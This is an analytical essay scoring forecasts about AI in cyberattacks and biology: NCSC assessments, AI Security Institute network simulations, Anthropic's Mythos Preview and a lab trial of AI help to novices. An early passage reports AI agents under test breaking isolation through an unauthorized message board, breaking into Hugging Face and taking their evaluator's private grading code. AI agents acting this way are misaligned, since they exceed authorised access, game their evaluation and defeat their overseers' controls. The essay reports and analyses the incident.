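The second assessment was a series of laboratory tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares successive models given the same computing budget. A model from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer model had finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. The simulation has no active defenders, and models incur no penalty for setting off alarms.

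In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into a real company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents built on the others' work on July 19 to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve its private grading code.

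Whether the NCSC's "unlikely" event has happened depends on four words.

| Event | Fully automated? | Advanced? | An attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No, people made the main decisions | State-backed group, mostly ordinary tools | Yes |
| Simulated network, 2026 | Yes | 32 steps, but no defenders | No real victim |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Yes, once OpenAI had started the agents | Hundreds of agents working together | Yes, but no person intended it |

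The espionage campaign doesn't contradict the NCSC's judgement, because the judgement was about "fully" automated attacks and people still made a few of the campaign's decisions. If the NCSC had written "largely automated", Anthropic's figure of 80–90% would have been hard to reconcile with the judgement. It is fair to ask how much those few decisions matter, since someone who approves six steps in an operation does much less than a hacking team used to.

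The word "attack" also excludes the simulation, unless the sentence is read literally. The NCSC said that the *development* of such attacks was unlikely, and a laboratory can develop an attack that nobody has used. By April 2026 a model could carry out every stage of an intrusion without help, at least on an undefended network. The NCSC's next sentence, about skilled people needing to stay involved, suggests that it meant real operations, but it should have said so explicitly.

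The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the assessment, because it happened to a real organization and no human hacker directed it. One can still dispute whether it was "advanced", a word the assessment doesn't define. Security professionals use it for attackers (a state's hackers are an "advanced persistent threat"), for methods such as exploiting a flaw that nobody else knows about, and more loosely for anything large and well organized. Seven hundred cooperating agents would be advanced in the loose sense. One can also object that the assessment was about what hostile people would do with AI, and that nobody at OpenAI was hostile. That is correct, so the break-in isn't misuse in the sense of deliberate harm. But the claim that skilled people would have to remain in the loop was still no longer true by July 2026 for anyone with models as capable as OpenAI's.

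The dispute has only a moderate effect on the score. Taking 30% as the middle of "unlikely", the Brier score is 0.09 if the event didn't happen and 0.49 if it did. An event with a 30% chance is not shocking when it occurs. It is even foreseeable, which is what California alleged about the break-in when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The sentence about skilled people does worse because the NCSC gave it no probability, so read literally it was a forecast of 100%.

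The judgement's end date is also ambiguous. "To 2027" may mean until the start of 2027, in which case the judgement expires on 31 December 2026, or until the end of 2027. In the same assessment, the NCSC warned that "Technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a 55–75% chance of something it hadn't expected. That warning was honest and probably right. At the start of December 2026 the agency published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose title describes something very like a surprise. But a forecaster can use such a warning to excuse any missed prediction, and it would have been more useful if the NCSC had said which of its other judgements a surprise was most likely to upset.

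### The predictions to 2028

The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. The agency published it around the time of its annual review, which appeared on November 3, 2026 and made the headline judgements public. The most important is that hackers will "highly likely" use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. According to Constantin, the agency also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states "will routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by then. In a June lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

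The ransomware judgement is the easiest to check in the three assessments. It gives a probability of 80–90% to one event, of a known type, against a class of targets that the government has defined. A single clear case would confirm it. Ransomware has already hit this kind of target without special help from AI, as when criminals attacked the National Health Service supplier Synnovis in 2024. Another such attack by 2028 is close to certain, so whether the prediction comes true depends almost entirely on what counts as "AI-powered".

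That could mean malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. Programmers of every sort now work this way, so by 2028 most ransomware might qualify, and 80–90% looks too low. It could also mean malware that consults a language model while it is running. Google's threat researchers reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had used a program against Ukraine that queried a language model for commands to run. Such malware is much rarer, and 80–90% for one ransomware attack of this kind on British infrastructure would be a bold forecast. It would also be easier to verify, because investigators might find the calls to the model in the program itself, whereas they would probably never learn whether a criminal had used a chatbot to write the code.

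Like many deadlines, this one is ambiguous. "By 2028" strictly means before that year begins, about fourteen months after publication. The headline of the NCSC's own press release, "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", extends the deadline to November 2028. Many readers will allow until the end of 2028.

The NCSC's headline also dropped the probability, and press coverage did the same. The Straits Times reported that Britain "must expect" an attack. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) presented the 80–90% probability as a certainty in its headline and as "likely" in the summary underneath, which means 55–75% on the yardstick. If 2028 passes without such an attack, critics will quote the headlines. The NCSC can fairly reply that it gave a 10–20% chance of no attack, but that reply would be stronger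 if its own headline had also allowed for that chance.

In his speech, Horne said that in the coming months the country faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. "Real prospect" isn't on the yardstick and "coming months" isn't a date, but his agency does count incidents. Even so, if nationally significant incidents rose from 80 to 200, it would be unclear even to a clairvoyant whether Horne had been right. The rise of 120 would be larger than the record rise of 115 in the year to August 2025, but the total would still be below that year's 204. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that officials saw the first signs in the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, more than a thousand in a month for the Linux kernel alone. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation,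 although the NCSC did report a marked rise in attacks three weeks later.

The 2025 assessment says it "builds on" the one from 2024, but it doesn't review whether the 2024 judgements were right. Neither The Straits Times nor Martin mentions such a review in reporting the 2026 launch, though their coverage focused on 2028. The agency has most of the data it would need to compare its forecasts with what happened, and it could have used the years in between to check whether events it called "almost certain" happen 95% of the time.

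### Judgements that rest on secret evidence

The NCSC could fairly reply that the public figures are a poor guide to what it knows, since all three assessments state that they combine academic, industry and public sources with classified intelligence. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 assessment, he said "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. Outsiders can't inspect the evidence, so they can't tell whether "unlikely" in May 2025 came from intercepted conversations between hackers or from a careful reading of published papers.

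Readers can check a forecast even if the reasons for it are secret. Secrecy makes scoring more valuable, because readers who can't judge the argument have only the track record to go on. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts did well, and their errors were mostly from being less confident than they should have been. If British analysts are as good, a published track record would reflect well on the NCSC.

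The difficulty is greater when the outcome is also secret. GCHQ may learn whether Russia "routinely" uses AI in its cyber operations by 2028, but the public may not. Only the agency that made the prediction could then judge whether it came true, using evidence that nobody else can see. Ransomware victims also have reasons to keep quiet, so even resolving the prediction about infrastructure may require the NCSC to confirm that AI was involved.

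Even the figures that officials make public can be hard for outsiders to interpret. In his June lecture, Horne mentioned about 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure. RUSI, the defense think tank that published an account of the lecture, says they occurred in the year to May 2026, or about 17 a month. Computer Weekly says they occurred between January and May, or about 40 a month. A forecast that used this figure as its baseline could be right under one account and badly wrong under the other.

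Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, and its members can see classified material. The NCSC could give the committee its resolution criteria when it publishes an assessment, and two years later the committee could announce which judgements had come true, without revealing how it knew. This would not satisfy somebody who distrusts the whole system, but it would mean the NCSC no longer judged its own forecasts. It would also stop the agency from publicizing only its successes by choosing what to declassify.

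AI companies are in a similar position, with trade secrets and users' privacy in place of state secrets. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign is based on its own logs. Security researchers complained at the time that the company hadn't published technical traces, such as the addresses the hackers used, that would help other defenders look for the same intruders or confirm the account. The 80–90% figure, which is central to judging the NCSC's "fully", is an estimate by the company that sold the tool, and no outsider has been able to recalculate it.

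## Claude Mythos and the warning of "months, not years"

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said the public would not get access because criminals could use it to hack. On June 22, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that AI was about to transform hacking and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." (The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence.) Neither warning included a probability, although Richard Horne signed the second, and his agency, the NCSC, attaches one to nearly every judgement in its own assessments.

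### Four claims in one announcement

Anthropic started a program called Project Glasswing, which gave the model to eleven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to find and fix the flaws in their software before attackers had a tool as good, and it offered to pay for up to $100 million of use.

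In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic made four claims. The first two were that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws in software and at exploiting them, which means writing code that uses a flaw to crash a program or take it over. Anthropic covered both with one phrase, "a leap in these cyber skills". The third was that other people would soon have similar models ("it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate"). The fourth was that, without safeguards, these abilities "could make cyberattacks of all kinds much more frequent and destructive".

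Claims with several parts are easy to defend afterwards, because the author can point to whichever part came true. If four independent parts each have a 70% chance of being right, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that all four are right and a 99% chance that at least one is. Anthropic's four claims depend on one another, so the gap between the two figures would be smaller, but still large.

The technical evidence was much stronger than OpenAI's had been for GPT-2. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws there into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the barrier that normally separates a web page from the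 rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's machine.

Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws it had found, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and a description would have helped attackers. Instead it published hashes of some of the reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and in practice nobody can recover the text from it or write a different text that matches. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of notifying the software's owner, so anyone could check the report against its hash and see whether Anthropic had kept its commitment. But the commitment covers only what Anthropic already had in April, so it can't be used to test whether attacks would increase.

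### Finding flaws and exploiting them

On June 11 the research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), reviewed the public evidence separately for each skill, which Anthropic's phrase did not distinguish.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted the scores of successive models by date. The scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, which would have reached its score around November 2026. The 90% interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but the model was early even at the low end. Anthropic never said how big a "leap" is, so someone could still argue that three months is too few to count as one, but the index at least gives them a specific number to argue about.

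Epoch AI could not do the same for finding flaws, because the best models had nearly reached the top score on every suitable benchmark. Instead, it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations had published. The total was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times the baseline in May. This increase doesn't prove that newer models were better at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal more searching. The chart would look the same if an organization had searched four times as hard with an older model and found 3.6 times as many flaws.

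A fair comparison would hold effort constant, and one of Anthropic's own tests came close. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview produced 595. So the new model probably found more crashes per attempt. But each attempt may have cost more, mild crashes are often not security flaws, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because Anthropic keeps the benchmark private.

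Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. It thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Both matter because people have to check each report.

Anthropic's researchers came to stress the same skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that the model's ability to build exploits and link them into complete attacks had "concerned us most". On the day of the announcement, Carlini and colleagues had already called public models "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" and much weaker at exploiting them, so the emphasis in May was not a retreat to the part of the claim that had held up. Anthropic drew the distinction in the technical post but left it out of the announcement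 that most people read.

### The curl maintainers' count

The evidence sceptics cite most often comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. In *curl up 2026 summary*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes a scan of its code that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for him. The May 6 report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After a few hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were behavior already described in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing".

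He also cautioned that curl is a single project, and that developers had already used other AI tools on it for most of a year, which led to between 200 and 300 fixes. The scan therefore measured what Mythos Preview could add after several competing tools had checked the same code. Stenberg thinks all modern models are good at finding flaws and that any project that hasn't used them probably has a huge number of undiscovered ones.

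Epoch AI took the result to suggest that earlier tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. Curl's later figures make that doubtful. Before the end of May, curl had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for the release that would fix the Mythos one, and by November it had confirmed 81 for the year. Unless most of these came from earlier reports or newer code, the scan missed many flaws, which makes it a poor guide to how many curl had left. It also counts against the idea that Mythos Preview was far better than other tools at finding flaws, since people using other tools found more.

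Curl also shows how much the number of security flaws depends on who is counting. In November an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects reported 45 security flaws in curl, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Curl's developers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw. The developers had recently raised their standard for calling something a security flaw, so they might have confirmed more of the reports a year earlier. When Anthropic hired contractors to check 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, they agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Those reports covered many projects, most of them less thoroughly tested than curl, so the two results are compatible. But a claim to have found "thousands" of serious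 flaws should name who judges them, because Anthropic's contractors and the developers who own the code may grade very differently.

### Two versions of the same model

One of the most quoted test results came from the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts in April. The model averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

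OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public, then finished the same simulation in three of ten attempts. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed this out on May 13 in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the same result. Withholding Mythos Preview looked pointless if a publicly available model was as capable, and sceptics added that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe.

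But the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which the institute received later, completed the simulation in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Epoch AI found that the early version was about level with GPT-5.5 and that the version Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners was far ahead of it. Schneier and his opponents could therefore cite different scores for "Mythos Preview" and both be correct.

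A gap of six successes to three in ten attempts is also less decisive than it sounds. If two models each succeeded 45% of the time, chance would produce a gap of three or more about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's index is better evidence because it draws on many tests. It put GPT-5.5 three months ahead of trend (with an interval of 1 to 5 months) and Mythos Preview seven months ahead.

In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip accused the sceptics of moving the goalposts, and argued that people who dismiss a capability as old because another model had it four months earlier are conceding that progress is very fast. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who says nothing had changed. It doesn't support Anthropic's narrower claim that this model stood out, which requires a comparison with its rivals at the time.

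### How many months?

Anthropic's announcement did not say when similar abilities would spread. On the same day, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said he expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that models anyone can download would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". Anthropic gave a new estimate on June 2 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

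| Who | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Graham, April 7 | Other companies release models with similar powers | October 2026 to October 2027 |
| Stamos, April | Downloadable models match the leading ones at finding bugs | About October 2026 |
| Anthropic, June 2 | Many other companies have such models and could release them without safeguards | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Five Eyes agencies, June 22 | AI transforms both attack and defense | "Months" |

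Graham and Anthropic gave similar windows for different events. Graham spoke of models being released, while Anthropic spoke in June of companies having them and of what companies could do with them. Outsiders can see a release but often can't tell what a company has in its laboratory. If GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, Graham's prediction was wrong because a comparable model went on sale too early, within about five weeks.

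The Five Eyes statement has no end date, and it isn't clear what would happen in those months. The agencies wrote that leading models would "exceed current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defense. The timeline could refer to the arrival of better models, their spread, or a change in the number of attacks. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be widely available to the public within the year, which is more precise than anything the agencies wrote. The AI Security Institute had used nearly the same words for something measurable. It wrote that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling "on the order of months, not years", and in February it estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months.

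Whether downloadable (open-weight) models had matched Mythos Preview by early December 2026 depends on the skill, but they probably had at finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that some open models were already finding bugs at a similar level. The startup AISLE says that small open models recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. Stamos's prediction, which was about finding bugs, has therefore held up well.

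It is less clear when open models will match Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. CyberScoop put open models six to eight months behind the leading companies, and IAPS's policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate of seven months for Chinese ones. Counting seven months from April gives November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so if open models trail the trend by seven months, they would match its exploits fourteen months after April, in June 2027. Using Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months widens that to between February and December 2027.

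This estimate would be too slow if progress has sped up, and there are signs that it has. The Next Web reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 81% on a hacking test even after Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the model's weights in November. Mythos Preview's results come from other tests, so the 81% score can't be used to tell whether the two models are equally capable.

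In June, Anthropic could have made the question easy to settle by writing, "By June 2, 2027, the AI Security Institute will report that models from at least three other companies have completed its 32-step simulation in at least half of 20 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. Probability: 75%." It could also have given a probability that at least one of those models would be open-weight, and included a rule for settling the forecast if the institute stopped publishing such results.

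### The autumn attacks

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September, three months after the Five Eyes alert, software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin reported, British officials still saw no such rise and pointed to the record number of fixes as evidence that the transformation was under way.

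The fixes are mostly the work of defenders. The Five Eyes agencies had predicted a change in "both offensive and defensive" abilities, so a rush of repairs partly fulfils their warning even if no attacker has done anything new. But most of the alert reads as a warning about attacks, and a reader who took it that way would have said in early November that it had not yet come true.

Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using security-testing programs, in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a company's defenses and try to break in. They ran these programs on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial models. One program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI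 had warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

The two British statements appear to conflict, since the rise had supposedly begun two months before officials said they could see none. The statements may refer to different figures, because AI-assisted attacks can multiply from a low starting point while the total number of attacks barely moves. Reports also take time to arrive, so the agency may have known less on November 3. In either case, anyone who judged the summer's warnings on that date would have reached a different conclusion from someone who waited until the end of the month. Resolution criteria need to leave time between the last day an attack can count and the day the resolver decides.

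The NCSC published no figure for the rise, but figures are available for Japan. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers every kind of unauthorized access, and a single break-in at a supplier could lead many of its customers to file reports. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. The warning extends the pattern to more countries but doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

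Together, these reports are fairly good evidence that AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn of 2026. Attacks made with AI usually look like those made without it, which makes attribution hard, but the problem is smaller here because the new programs are noisy and easy to detect. The timing also fits the warning of "months, not years", since September is five months after Anthropic's announcement and three after the Five Eyes alert.

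The evidence supports part of each warning. The Five Eyes agencies had said that AI increases the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of threats. In November, the NCSC reported greater speed and scale, but also said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Anthropic had said that attacks could become more frequent and more destructive. There is evidence that they became more frequent, but the NCSC and FBI described no comparable rise in damage in their warnings.

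The cause also differed somewhat from the one Anthropic had described, which was that a new level of skill would spread and attacks would follow. The attackers in November used cheap, widely available models to find forgotten passwords and unprotected entrances. Stenberg, who doubted that Mythos Preview was special, had written in May that anyone with some time could now find security problems. He and Anthropic would both have expected more attacks, so the rise gives little reason to prefer one view over the other.

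Anthropic could answer that Project Glasswing held the worse attacks back. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and attackers can't use the ones that were fixed. But Anthropic said that month that checking and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck, so the number found is a poor measure of protection. The partners' head start was also imperfect, since Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. To show that the precaution worked, Anthropic would need to publish how many of the flaws the partners had fixed and, ideally, how many were later targeted by attackers.

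The time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw is another measure that would separate Anthropic's view from Stenberg's. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In tests that Axios described in June, Mythos Preview studied fixes for 21 flaws in the core of an operating system and built eight working exploits, the slowest in 5.7 hours. If that skill had spread to criminals, the time to first attack, which the NCSC already put at days in 2025, should fall to hours before the damage grows, which makes it a leading indicator. Like the NCSC, Anthropic could have tied its warning to a published estimate of that time, and said in April how far it expected the figure to fall by the following spring.

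## Forecasts of AI help to novices in biology, tested by a trial

Unlike cyberattacks, which are common enough to count every month, deliberate epidemics are so rare that a forecaster could wait a lifetime for a result. Researchers who worry about AI and biological weapons have therefore tried to forecast how much AI helps untrained people do laboratory work, an effect that should appear earlier. In the summer of 2025 a nonprofit ran a trial to measure this effect, and 77 people forecast the result before learning it.

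### "Two to three years"

On July 25, 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee what the company had found in six months of work with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI systems could already supply part of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected "in 2-3 years", he saw "a substantial risk" that they would "fill in all the missing pieces" without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*).

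This claim has a date range and a condition, which is more than most warnings of the time had. But "substantial risk" isn't a number, and Amodei didn't publicly list the missing pieces. He had good reason not to, since the list would help an attacker, but without it outsiders can't tell when AI has supplied the last piece. The claim is also about what AI could do, so it doesn't predict an attack.

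The condition about guardrails soon dropped out of the forecast. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows that Amodei omitted it when he spoke, ending with "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written version, had already told the hearing that several witnesses expected some of the worst biological dangers in two years. IBJ's news story *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported Amodei's fear that AI could be used this way "in as little as two years".

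The period Amodei named ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and nobody reported a large biological attack carried out with AI's help, so anyone who read his warning as a forecast of attacks would call it wrong. The written version is harder to judge. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thought models were "approaching" the point where, without safeguards, they could help somebody with a science degree outside biology through the whole process. So two and a half years after the testimony, he did not think AI had clearly supplied all the missing pieces.

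In the same essay, Amodei accuses sceptics of changing their objection. He says that in 2023 they objected that Google already had all the necessary information, and that once this was plainly untrue, they "retreated" to the objection that AI couldn't help anyone from start to finish. Changing objections is legitimate if sceptics concede the first point, and the second objection is a fair response to a claim about "all the missing pieces".

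Amodei also wrote that he would bet against attacks starting as soon as they became possible, because few people with the means would have the motive or the patience. He wrote this in advance, so it isn't an excuse for a failed prediction. But he didn't say how many years without an attack would lower his estimate, only that he saw a serious risk of a major attack over "a few years".

If no attack happens, a company can also credit its guardrails. Anthropic added stronger ones to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. But researchers can learn what AI can do without guardrails before any attack, by giving people unprotected models and watching how far they get. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was doing this on the day the two years in Amodei's forecast ended.

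### The risk of an epidemic in 2028

Meanwhile, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, had collected forecasts for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

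The institute then described thirteen things that AI might be able to do in early 2026, and asked for the probability again given each one. One concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test, and the generalists answered similarly.

Most of the experts thought AI would reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written answers about biological threats. The checkable part of the forecast was therefore wrong by at least five years.

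A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test can't consistently give AI more than a 20% chance of passing, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. After learning that AI has passed, the same forecaster should raise their estimate to 1.5%. The 20% limit is only approximate for the group, because the published figures are medians of many people's answers.

A conditional forecast is a commitment of this kind, but nobody can enforce it. Once the condition is met, the forecaster can decide that the test was easier than it looked. Even if that is correct, it changes what the forecast meant, so forecasters should say beforehand whether passing the test is enough by itself.

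### What the trial measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers turned off.

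The trial had five tasks. Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants worked with a kind of virus that can't reproduce by itself. Before anyone started, the researchers publicly registered that they would measure the share of each group that finished all three core tasks. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers changed one threshold for success after the work had ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group.

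Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated, using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had registered.

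So few people finished that the trial could only have detected a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

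### What 77 forecasters had expected

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median answers. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

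| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for the AI group was far too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes in only about one in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, that would have happened in about one in 280 trials. The internet group's result did not rule out its forecast of 12%, which would give five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

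Superforecasters came closest, and virologists were furthest off even though they knew the work best. On uplift, however, the virologists were closer than the superforecasters. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, the superforecasters expected it to double, and AI had no visible effect. Both forecasts fall within the trial's 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't settle which was closer. The institute had asked for the two success rates beforehand, so nobody can pick whichever measure suits them. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from the ranking.

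The institute had also asked all 77 about the risk in 2028 of an outbreak that killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%. By then, SecureBio's test had shown AI matching the top virologists, a result that the experts in the earlier study had tied to a risk of 1.5%. The lower figure suggests that forecasters found the result less alarming than the earlier panel had expected to, but it doesn't prove that anybody broke a commitment, because the panels and the wording of the questions differed.

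Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The pattern was similar among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, with six lowering their estimates, eight keeping them the same and one raising theirs.

It would be unfair to some of the 30 who didn't change their forecasts to compare them with Tetlock's experts, who changed their minds less than their own earlier answers required. The result would not have surprised a person who had expected AI to be of little help. The question also covered accidental leaks from laboratories, and someone who thinks most of the risk lies there has no reason to change their forecast because of how novices do with a chatbot.

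The participants also forecast what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The same people had earlier expected 27% with 2025 models, more than double their new forecast for 2030. They may have overcorrected. Forecasters in this field have expected AI to pass the tests later than it did and to help novices more than it did.

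A repeat of the same size, with two groups of 76 people, couldn't confirm the forecast for 2030. Telling an 11% success rate from the internet group's 6.6% would take about 650 people in each group. If the gap between the groups were 15 percentage points, the repeat would detect it roughly three-quarters of the time.

### Two explanations of the result

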